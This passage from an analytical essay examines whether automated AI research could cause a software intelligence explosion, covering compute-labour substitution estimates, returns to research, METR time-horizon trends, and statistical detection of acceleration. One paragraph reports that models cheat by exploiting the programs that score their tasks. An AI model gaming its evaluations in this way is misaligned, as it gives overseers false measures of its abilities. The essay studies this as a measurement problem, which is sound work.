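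Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is fair for the frontier-experiments column, but the adjusted estimate of 0.89 is below 1, the threshold that matters in their theory, while 2.58 is above it. With a standard error of 0.10, the adjusted estimate is also consistent with values slightly above 1. The estimate from 2020 onwards is consistent with values below 1.

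The raw-compute estimate is sensitive to details, and the frontier-experiments estimate is stable but partly an artefact of the assumed third. If Axel chose the raw-compute equation and Dana the frontier-experiments equation, both would report a good fit. As long as training compute and research compute kept growing together, more records from the same companies would make each of them more certain, as Berk's theorem predicts.

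### What each σ implies for an explosion

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that L grows with A while K stays constant. The number of frontier experiments also stays constant, because a better algorithm increases the effective amount of research compute and training compute by the same factor. In both versions, then, one input grows and the other doesn't, and the versions differ only in the value of σ.

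If σ is above 1, F eventually grows in proportion to L. Growth then accelerates without limit if r is above 1. The raw-compute estimate of σ is 2.58, so whether growth accelerates without limit depends on r.

If σ equals 1, F grows only as L^(1−γ), and the condition becomes r·(1−γ) > 1.

If σ is below 1, F can't rise above γ^(σ/(σ−1)) · K however many researchers there are. Because research effort is capped, the growth rate of A, which is effort^λ / A^β, must fall as A rises unless β is negative. A negative β would mean that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion too. With an estimate of σ near zero, no realistic value of r produces an explosion.

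The ceiling on research effort can still be high when σ is below 1. If compute and researchers start with equal weights and equal amounts, adding unlimited researchers without more compute multiplies effort by 2^(σ/(1−σ)). That is a factor of 2 for σ = 0.5 and about 30 for σ = 0.83. Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* also gets a speed-up of about 30 times, from a formula equivalent to σ = 0.83. At that pace, a decade of progress at the present rate would take four months. For someone preparing for a takeoff, whether σ is 0.5 or 0.8 may therefore matter more than whether it is 0.9 or 1.1, although only the second difference determines whether growth is explosive in the mathematical sense.

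### Published estimates of r

Most estimates of r divide the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort, which gives r as long as both rates are steady. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress, describes this shortcut as the conventional model in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

The best records come from chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* measures output by the improvement in Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers estimate how much playing strength each change adds. The paper converts these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measures effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. Its estimate of r is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is slightly below the threshold but does not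 exclude values above it.

For computer vision, reinforcement learning, and programs that solve logical puzzles or linear optimisation problems, only an average rate of improvement over several years was available. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of people publishing relevant papers, and updated a broad prior with that single rate. The median r was above 1 in all four cases, but never significantly. Some value of r will always match a single rate, so these data can't test the model, and Epoch AI therefore gives more weight to chess. For the American economy as a whole, earlier research put r at about 0.32, and Epoch AI's replication gave 0.25.

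Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the same approach to AI alone in the forum post where they called the debate's data weak. Chan and colleagues rely on these results, which have central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, so only the interval for language models excludes a fizzle.

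To work out how fast progress would accelerate, Chan and colleagues average the exponents over the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and so r = 1.39. They assume software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as it is today.

That calculation depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of discovery by 2.6, but Jones's version of the law caps λ at 1. With λ = 1 and the same r, β would be 0.72 and the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months. The data constrain the ratio more than the individual exponents, so it is less certain how fast an explosion would be than whether one is possible.

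Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback from AI to AI research could overcome diminishing returns. Forethought, a research group concerned with the transition to advanced AI, published the paper. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli compares the published figures for r with his own and gives Forethought's range as 1 to 4.

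Tadepalli, an economist at the research centre GovAI, objects to treating all researchers as interchangeable, which implies that some number of first-year students would equal the best AI researcher in the world. He divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI systems can do, and efficiency is how much work they do per unit of compute on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because the tasks left to humans would limit progress if only efficiency improved, and the same amount of compute would be spread over more tasks if only capability improved.

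Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns of 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, the yearly growth in efficiency divided by the yearly growth in research staff, both in logarithms. The 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52. His estimate of capability returns is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. He then drew the six inputs 200,000 times from ranges that span the published evidence, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He says this share is not the probability of an explosion. It depends on the ranges he chose and on a model that omits compute for experiments.

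A σ below 1 does not prevent an explosion in his model, although it does in Whitfill and Wu's. His σ, which he sets at 0.61, measures how well one research task can replace another. The scarce input in his model is human labour on tasks that AI can't yet do, and the share of such tasks shrinks as AI becomes more capable. Whitfill and Wu's scarce input is compute for experiments, which doesn't become less important as software improves.

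| Estimate | Output | Effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chess | strength of Stockfish, in computing time | tests of proposed changes | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Epoch AI, four other kinds of software | average rate of improvement | authors of papers | medians above 1 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | training efficiency | publications | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | training efficiency | publications | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) |
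| Forethought, several domains | doubling times | growth of inputs | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli, language models and vision | mainly the cost of running models | staff at laboratories | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) |

The rows are less independent than they look, because most of them include computer vision. Even Tadepalli's figure for efficiency growth pools four estimates, one of which is for vision. Several central values above 1 are therefore weaker evidence than they would be from independent studies.

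The four rates of efficiency progress that Tadepalli pools also differ widely. They are 1.17 a year from the falling price of running models at a fixed score, 0.99 from the compute needed to train language models, 0.92 from vision, and 0.09 from a study that retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. Dividing each by his figure for staff growth gives returns of 1.36, 1.15, 1.07 and 0.10. He calculates that knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all five other inputs together.

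The lowest rate comes from a study that accounts for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, and only a factor of about 2.6 came from changes that would have helped at any scale. If that is right, most of the software progress in the record happened because compute was also growing.

### Counting researchers but not their computers

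Chan and colleagues warn that this confusion of software progress with the growth of compute biases estimates of r upwards. A short derivation shows how large the bias can be. Let research effort be the Cobb–Douglas combination E = K^γ · L^(1−γ), and write gK, gL and gA for the growth rates of research compute, labour and software. In steady growth these satisfy:

gA = r · [ γ·gK + (1−γ)·gL ]

An observer who counts only researchers divides gA by gL and reads

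estimate = r · [ (1−γ) + γ·gK/gL ]

For illustration, suppose that r = 1 and γ = 0.5, and that compute grows four times as fast as labour. The observer then estimates the returns to be 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 and expects an explosion.

If AI automates the research while compute stays fixed, labour becomes proportional to A and effort grows as A^(1−γ), so growth accelerates only if r·(1−γ) is above 1. Here that product is 0.5, so growth slows. The observer's estimate of 2.5 is five times as high, partly because he credits researchers with progress that came from more compute, and partly because compute will stop growing in the scenario he is forecasting.

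With steady growth, his model fits his records perfectly, and each further year makes him more certain that r is 2.5. He would notice a problem only if the ratio of compute growth to labour growth changed. If compute growth fell to the rate of labour growth, software growth would eventually fall by 60% even though hiring had not changed, and his estimate of r would drift from 2.5 towards 1. He might then conclude that ideas had suddenly become harder to find.

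*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the return to research off the balanced growth path, when growth rates are not steady, as an open task. In the example, the observer could discover his error only in such periods.

Ho and Whitfill give enough figures to try this on real data. They put the yearly growth of OpenAI's compute spending at about 1.3 and of its staff at about 0.85, both in logarithms, and the growth of software efficiency at about 1.1. They guess that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending, and this share equals γ in a Cobb–Douglas model with competitive markets.

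| What the forecaster counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 1.1 / 0.85 | 1.29 |
| Staff and compute | 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) | 0.96 |
| Staff and compute, with compute then held fixed | 0.33 × 0.96 | 0.32 |

The first line implies an explosion, and the last implies a rapid fizzle. If σ is well above 1, the middle number is the relevant one, and it is nearly at the threshold.

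Other omissions bias estimates of r downward. Laboratories borrow ideas from university researchers, whose numbers and computing power have probably grown more slowly than the laboratories' own. Counting them would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise r. Chan and colleagues add that most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training. They also think greater capability may be worth more than additional copies, since many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one excellent one. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to subtract them from the compute bias.

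### The two cases

People who expect an explosion can accept that compute has mattered and still think the fizzle calculation misleading, because it holds γ at two thirds. With σ above 1, compute matters less as the number of researchers grows. If σ = 2.58, r = 1.39 and compute starts with two thirds of the weight, the condition for acceleration is met once the number of researchers has grown about fifteenfold. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could already run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies employ thousands, so full automation would pass that point immediately.

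They also have a reason to expect σ to be high. A company with unlimited talent could design experiments more carefully, choose them better and do more of them on small models. Extrapolation from very small training runs already works in some cases. In the frontier-experiments equation, better extrapolation raises x, and if AI systems kept raising x, the number of useful experiments would grow even with a fixed supply of chips. Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic result assumes that AI systems are no better than people at extrapolating.

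People who expect a fizzle reply that someone must eventually test each idea at full scale, and that thinking harder does not make the test run faster. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because new hardware let researchers explore more complex ideas, so it does not regard its own estimates as strong evidence for an explosion driven by software alone. The estimate of r is below 1 for chess, which has the best data, and far below 1 for the wider economy. An estimate above 1 from years when compute was growing fast is what one would expect if compute were the limiting factor.

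For software alone with a fixed stock of chips, present evidence favors the compute argument. The optimistic case needs r to stay high enough after the correction for compute and σ to be above 1, and the only direct evidence for a σ above 1 comes from a regression whose result changes with the compute prices used. But the frontier-experiments estimate is too weak to settle the question in favor of the compute argument.

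A different reply drops the assumption of fixed chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software helps people design better chips, and better chips help people write better software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no sector could cause explosive growth alone.

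In the earlier illustration, with r = 1 and γ = 0.5, software progress alone fizzles out. But suppose every 1% improvement in software also leads to κ% more compute, used both for experiments and for running AI researchers. Effort then grows as A^(0.5+κ), and growth accelerates if κ is above 0.5, even though the returns in the software sector haven't changed.

In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to recent trends, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produced a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. The result depends on estimates of how strongly each sector helps the others, which are at least as hard to obtain as r. The simulation also concerns a slower process than the one the two camps dispute. New chip factories take years to build, so a feedback loop that runs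 through hardware would give governments and companies more time to respond than one that runs through software in months.

### Experiments that could separate the models

The records cannot settle these questions because compute, staff and the size of frontier models all grew together. Ho and Whitfill therefore call for experiments, such as giving randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. Random assignment would separate the effect of compute from the effects of everything else that changes over time. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials of this kind to measure σ.

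The size of the budget change would matter a great deal. The table shows how much research effort falls when a team keeps its people but loses some of its compute, assuming both inputs start with equal weights and amounts.

| σ | Half the compute | One hundredth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 27% less | 65% less |
| 1 | 29% less | 90% less |
| 0.5 | 33% less | 98% less |
| near 0 | 50% less | 99% less |

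An experiment that halves budgets could hardly distinguish an estimate of 2.58 from one of 0.5, because researchers differ from each other by far more than six percentage points. Cutting budgets to one hundredth could distinguish them, and would also be closer to the conditions of full automation, when researchers would be plentiful and compute scarce. However, few laboratories would willingly cut a good team's budget that much.

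Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much of past software progress came from better data instead of better algorithms, and how often a method that works in small training runs still works in large ones, which is the question of how large x is. They concede that testing a method at the frontier takes as much compute as a frontier training run, and only a handful of companies have that much.

Better records would also help. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require the companies to report how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu could then replace the assumed third with a measured figure for each company and year.

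## Two readings of the growth in the length of AI tasks

Many forecasters skip the inputs to AI research and extrapolate what the resulting systems can do. The data series they use most comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. This horizon grew from under four minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 to about twelve hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Few people dispute that the growth has been at least roughly exponential, but forecasters disagree about whether each doubling comes sooner than the last and whether the recent pace can continue.

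### How METR computes a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon. The version METR adopted in January 2026 uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. To find how long most tasks take people, METR hires workers with about five years of relevant experience on average, asks them to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

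As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. We can write the curve as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (h/H)^b)

where h is the human time for the task, H is the 50% horizon and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When h equals H the probability is one half. For a probability of 80%, (h/H)^b has to be 1/4, so the 80% horizon is H divided by 4^(1/b). For GPT-5, METR first published a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, compared with those of earlier models. The two figures imply a b of about 0.81, and with that slope GPT-5 would complete about 26% of eight-hour tasks.

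A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours, because the people it times start without any background knowledge of the project.

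The table gives values from METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon, minutes | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Akimov gives its horizon as 14.5 hours in the personal blog *AGI Progress Journal*, while *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, gives about 12. In early March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which probably explains the difference. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

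METR has since looked for other ways to measure the strongest models. In its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it used five separate tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities still follow an exponential trend. The models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

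### The doubling time depends on where the fit starts

*Time Horizon 1.1* gives a different doubling time for each starting year. The last two columns of this table show what each would mean for a model that starts at 12 hours.

| Models since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 44 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 83 hours |
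| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 209 hours |

Part of the speed-up comes from a change in METR's tasks. On the earlier set of 170 tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. On the new set, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It did not retest models from before 2023, so the 196-day figure combines old and new measurements.

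Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found the same dependence on the older tasks. He put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Before 2025, he had seen reasonable arguments for horizons of about eight hours by August of that year, but GPT-5 reached little more than two. He therefore concluded that progress was probably somewhat, but not much, faster than before.

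### Three explanations

METR fits a steady exponential, which matched the data for models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. It adds that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

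Cotra made her forecast in the same way. Early in 2026 the best model could handle tasks of about five hours, and that length had been doubling a little less than twice a year. This implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours in February, which was more than half of the expected growth, measured in doublings. Forecasters who believe in steady growth can still fit an exponential after such a surprise by starting the fit at a later date, which gives a shorter doubling time.

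Akimov instead concluded that the doubling time was shrinking. He had used a constant 89 days, but after Claude Opus 4.6 he switched to an accelerating curve with a current doubling time of about 77 days and forecast a horizon of 60 hours by July 2026. He was reacting to a very short stretch of data. Between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from 394 to 870 minutes in 56 days, which is a doubling every 49 days if the whole increase reflects progress.

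*AI 2027*, a scenario published by a group of forecasters in 2025, also used a curve in which each doubling takes less time than the last. The curve predicted an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. After METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes, a commenter in tdo's thread called the result strong evidence against the curve and did not expect any model that year to reach eight times that horizon. However, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, so the curve was only a few months early. Someone who believes in acceleration can respond to a model that falls below the curve by keeping the curve's shape and moving the date at which it becomes infinite.

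The remaining explanation is that growth sped up because companies increased their spending faster. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano tentatively trace a large part of the speed-up to budgets and other inputs that grew faster than before. They do not settle how much AI systems contributed by helping with research. If spending is the cause, progress will slow when spending can no longer grow so fast. Forecasters who expect this often point to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. A company can raise the compute for such training fiftyfold just by raising the training's share of the budget from 1% to 50%, but only once.

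People who hold this view can respond to a surprise by changing the list of inputs. If growth stays fast while training compute grows at its old rate, they can add data, staff, experiments, or the compute that AI agents use to help researchers. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the median researcher at OpenAI used about $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. One analyst can count the same use of agents as spending, and another can count it as AI speeding up its own development.

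### Twelve hours, doubled

To see how far apart the explanations are, suppose a model has a horizon of 12 hours and the next doubling takes four months. If every doubling takes four months, three take 12 months and six take 24. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, three take 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 = 10.8 months and six take 18.7. The lengths form a geometric series that adds up to 4/0.1 = 40 months, so the accelerating curve becomes infinite after 40 months. As a smooth curve it is

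H(t) = 12 · (40 / (40 − t))^6.58

with t in months. This is von Foerster's hyperbola with a larger exponent. For growth that slows down, we can let each doubling take 10% longer than the last.

| Months from now | Each doubling 10% longer | All doublings 4 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33 hours | 34 hours | 35 hours |
| 12 | 81 hours | 96 hours | 125 hours |
| 24 | 370 hours | 770 hours | 5,000 hours |
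| 36 | 1,300 hours | 6,100 hours | 45 million hours |

After a year, the highest and lowest curves differ by a factor of about 1.5. The upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its estimate, so measuring a single model could not distinguish the curves at that point. After three years, one curve gives a horizon of about eight months of full-time work and another gives more than 20,000 years.

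A forecaster can also keep either wrong reading in line with the data. Suppose each doubling really takes 10% less time than the last, and she fits a steady exponential to the latest three. After doublings of 4, 3.6 and 3.24 months, she estimates 3.6 months for the next one, which takes 2.9, so her estimate is about 24% too long. A year later she fits the latest three again and gets a shorter time, but it is still about 24% too long. Her curve always fits the recent past fairly well, and the only warning is that her estimates are always too long.

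Suppose that growth is steady and Axel, who believes in acceleration, draws his hyperbola through 12 hours at the start and the latest value, with the exponent fixed at 6.58. At first, his curve reaches infinity 40 months after the start. A year later, that date has moved to 44 months, and after two years it is 51 months. Each year the date slips by several months but less than 12, so he sees the singularity getting closer even though growth isn't accelerating.

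Ord argues that growth can only become infinite if the time each feedback loop takes, from better AI to better research to the next AI, shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training and testing a model takes time. Li and colleagues prove that in their model any fixed delay between an improvement and its use in research prevents a singularity, however high the returns to research. With a three-month delay and Chan and colleagues' estimate of the returns, the logarithm of software quality would double about every 6.4 months. That is still faster than any exponential, so ruling out growth becoming infinite does not rule out acceleration.

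### How many improvements an observer needs

Li and colleagues' detection test, which we met earlier, tells us how soon steady growth and acceleration become distinguishable. Improvements arrive at an average rate q₀ that either stays constant or rises by a factor of e^ℓ after each one. The observer records the waiting times τ₀, τ₁ and so on until n improvements have arrived, and then decides once. The best test adds up the log-likelihood ratio of the two descriptions:

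L = sum over k from 0 to n−1 of [ kℓ − (e^(kℓ) − 1) · q₀ · τ_k ]

Each wait adds kℓ to L, the case for acceleration, and subtracts an amount proportional to the wait's length, so short waits raise L and long ones lower it. The observer decides in favor of acceleration if L is above a threshold.

If growth really accelerates, the average of L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two descriptions of the whole record. The first wait contributes nothing, because both descriptions give it the same rate. By the wait numbered k the rates differ by a factor of e^(kℓ), and that wait contributes

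kℓ − 1 + e^(−kℓ), which is about (kℓ)²/2 while kℓ is small.

The sum of k² up to n is about n³/3, so the total evidence is about ℓ²n³/6. A record twice as long therefore gives about eight times as much evidence, most of it from the latest improvements. If the two descriptions had different but constant rates, each wait would contribute the same amount, and the evidence would grow only in proportion to n.

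For an error rate of 5% in both directions, the evidence has to reach about 5.4, or odds of roughly 220 to 1. Setting ℓ²n³/6 equal to this value and solving for n gives the cube-root law, in which n is proportional to ℓ^(−2/3). If acceleration per improvement is one-eighth as large, the observer needs four times as many improvements.

Li and colleagues also computed exact values, assuming an acceleration in line with Chan and colleagues' central estimates and a starting pace of one doubling every 4.5 months. I added the total progress by the time of the decision.

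| Size of one improvement | Improvements needed | Total progress by then | Average time to decision | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.7-fold | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| doubling | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| tenfold | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

If progress comes in doublings, the observer needs nine of them to decide, and by then about 9% of the expected time to the singularity is left. (The cube-root formula gives seven or eight doublings, because it is exact only for small ℓ.) If each improvement is 1% instead, the observer can decide when 60% of the time is left.

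The size of the improvements someone sees depends partly on whether they work at the company. An outsider following METR's chart sees a few model releases a year, and the length of tasks more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. An Anthropic employee can see the small gains that make up that increase as they happen. If those gains arrive independently, as in the model, the employee might be able to tell acceleration from steady growth long before the public could.

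We can apply the test to the example in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so ℓ is 0.105. After six doublings the evidence averages 0.27, or odds of about 1.3 to 1. The observer would need 15 or 16 doublings, which would take about 32 of the 40 months. By then, a 12-hour horizon would have grown to at least 200 years of full-time work.

Most of the assumptions favour the observer, who knows the starting rate, how strong any acceleration would be, and that it would have begun with the first observation. Li and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that an observer who doesn't know the starting rate needs about 1.6 times as many improvements. That would raise the number of doublings needed from nine to about fourteen, with perhaps two weeks left on average. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no test with a fixed number of observations can guarantee a useful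 error rate. The theorem also doesn't cover repeating the test after every new model, which raises the risk of a false alarm.

The model assumes very irregular waiting times, with a standard deviation as large as their average, which makes it harder to tell whether progress is accelerating. Real progress may be smoother if the efforts of thousands of researchers average out, and fewer doublings would then be enough. A real observer also has other evidence, such as how much of the research AI systems are doing. Some observers may therefore need fewer than nine doublings, but the figure is still a reason to doubt anyone who claims to see acceleration, or to rule it out, from two or three new models.

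### Problems with the measurements

Li and colleagues' observer sees progress without error, but METR's horizon estimates contain error. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those. The rest have estimated times. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate with the old tasks to a still large 2.3 times with the new ones.

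The unit of measurement may also be uneven. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 models. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

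This matters for the 89-day figure because the best models crossed the easy range in 2024. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, METR's values rose from 5 to 57 minutes, doubling about every 80 days. The doubling time was about 115 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, and about 60 days from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6. So part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may have come from the scale. The latest stretch is outside the easy range, but it includes only two models, and their horizons depend on the small number of long tasks.

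*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler, tested how errors in the human task times affect the trend. METR treats each task's time as exact and ignores failed human attempts. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same number moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for example if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

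Models also cheat, for example by exploiting the program that scores them. METR searches the runs for signs of cheating, and several people then review the suspicious ones and decide whether to change the score. METR obtained three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it scored the cheating. This choice matters because a small change in the success rate can change the horizon a lot on the logistic curve. With GPT-5's slope, counting another tenth of the runs at the horizon as successes raises the success rate there from 50% to 60%, which multiplies the odds by 1.5 and the horizon by 1.5^(1/0.81), or about 1.6.

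Naam objects, more basically, that tasks a program can score are cleaner than real work. He adjusted OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' tasks for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and still found an 80% horizon of only about 16 minutes. Google's figure was about nine minutes. Forecasts that extend METR's series with a general capability index give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon for real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

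Growth looks faster in OpenAI's figures. According to iXBT, its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If the success curve had GPT-5's slope, the horizon would have grown about 3.6-fold in seven or eight months, doubling about every four months, which is close to the pace of METR's series. The two findings are compatible if agents have become better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents as the models improved, which could bias the figures in either direction.

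### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by combining many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI designed the scale so that exponential growth in ability appears as a constant number of points a year. Its fitted trend for the best models becomes steeper in April 2024. Naam reports that about five points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year since late 2024 implies that the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. On its own version of the index, OpenAI measured 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which implies a doubling every 3.7 months.

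A line with one bend is a compromise between steady and accelerating growth. It predicts that the growth rate will stay constant after the bend, and later data can refute that. Forecasters who respond to such data by adding a second bend lose the advantage of a testable prediction. A series that needs a new bend every eighteen months is hard to distinguish from one that accelerates smoothly.

There may already be a second bend at Anthropic. The company gave METR access to unpublished results from August to October 2026 for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, which is that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's own version of the index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.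 In the example with shrinking doublings, the pace takes 20 months to double.

METR is confident that faster growth of training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This contradicts the simplest version of the spending explanation, but not a version that counts the cost of AI agents, staff and data.

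The choice of starting date matters here too. METR compares recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. A company can speed up by catching up while the industry's best score rises at its old rate. OpenAI's figure is only 17% above Epoch AI's, a much smaller difference than the one at Anthropic, although this compares one company with the whole industry and the two figures start from different dates.

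Unreleased models also affect which reading fits the data. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after it. He thinks Anthropic's internal models rule this out. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026 and continue the faster growth. An observer needs more points in a short period to tell a jump from a change of slope. However, all models need to be dated by the same event. If an analyst dated public models by their release and internal ones by the end of training, the newest points would appear months too early and the curve would look steeper than it is.

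Outsiders can check this only to a limited extent. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR also says that much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are uncertain how to weigh them.

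## A seller with the wrong demand curve and Berk–Nash equilibrium

The forecasters in the last three sections only observed their data, but someone who sets a price, a research budget or an interest rate learns from results that their own decisions helped to produce. A shop that always charges 10 collects plenty of evidence about how many people buy at 10 but no direct evidence about demand at other prices, so the owner has to rely on a model to predict sales at those prices.

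### The two conditions

Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, worked out where such learning can come to rest when the model is wrong. Their learner faces the same decision again and again. As in the first section, D(θ, a) is the divergence of θ from the truth when the learner takes action a. Let σ(a) be the share of the time in which he takes it. The overall misfit of θ is the weighted average

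K(σ, θ) = sum over all actions a of σ(a) · D(θ, a)

A pattern of action σ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if some belief meets two conditions:

1. Given the belief, no other action is better than the ones the learner takes under σ.
2. The belief gives weight only to values of θ with the smallest K(σ, θ).

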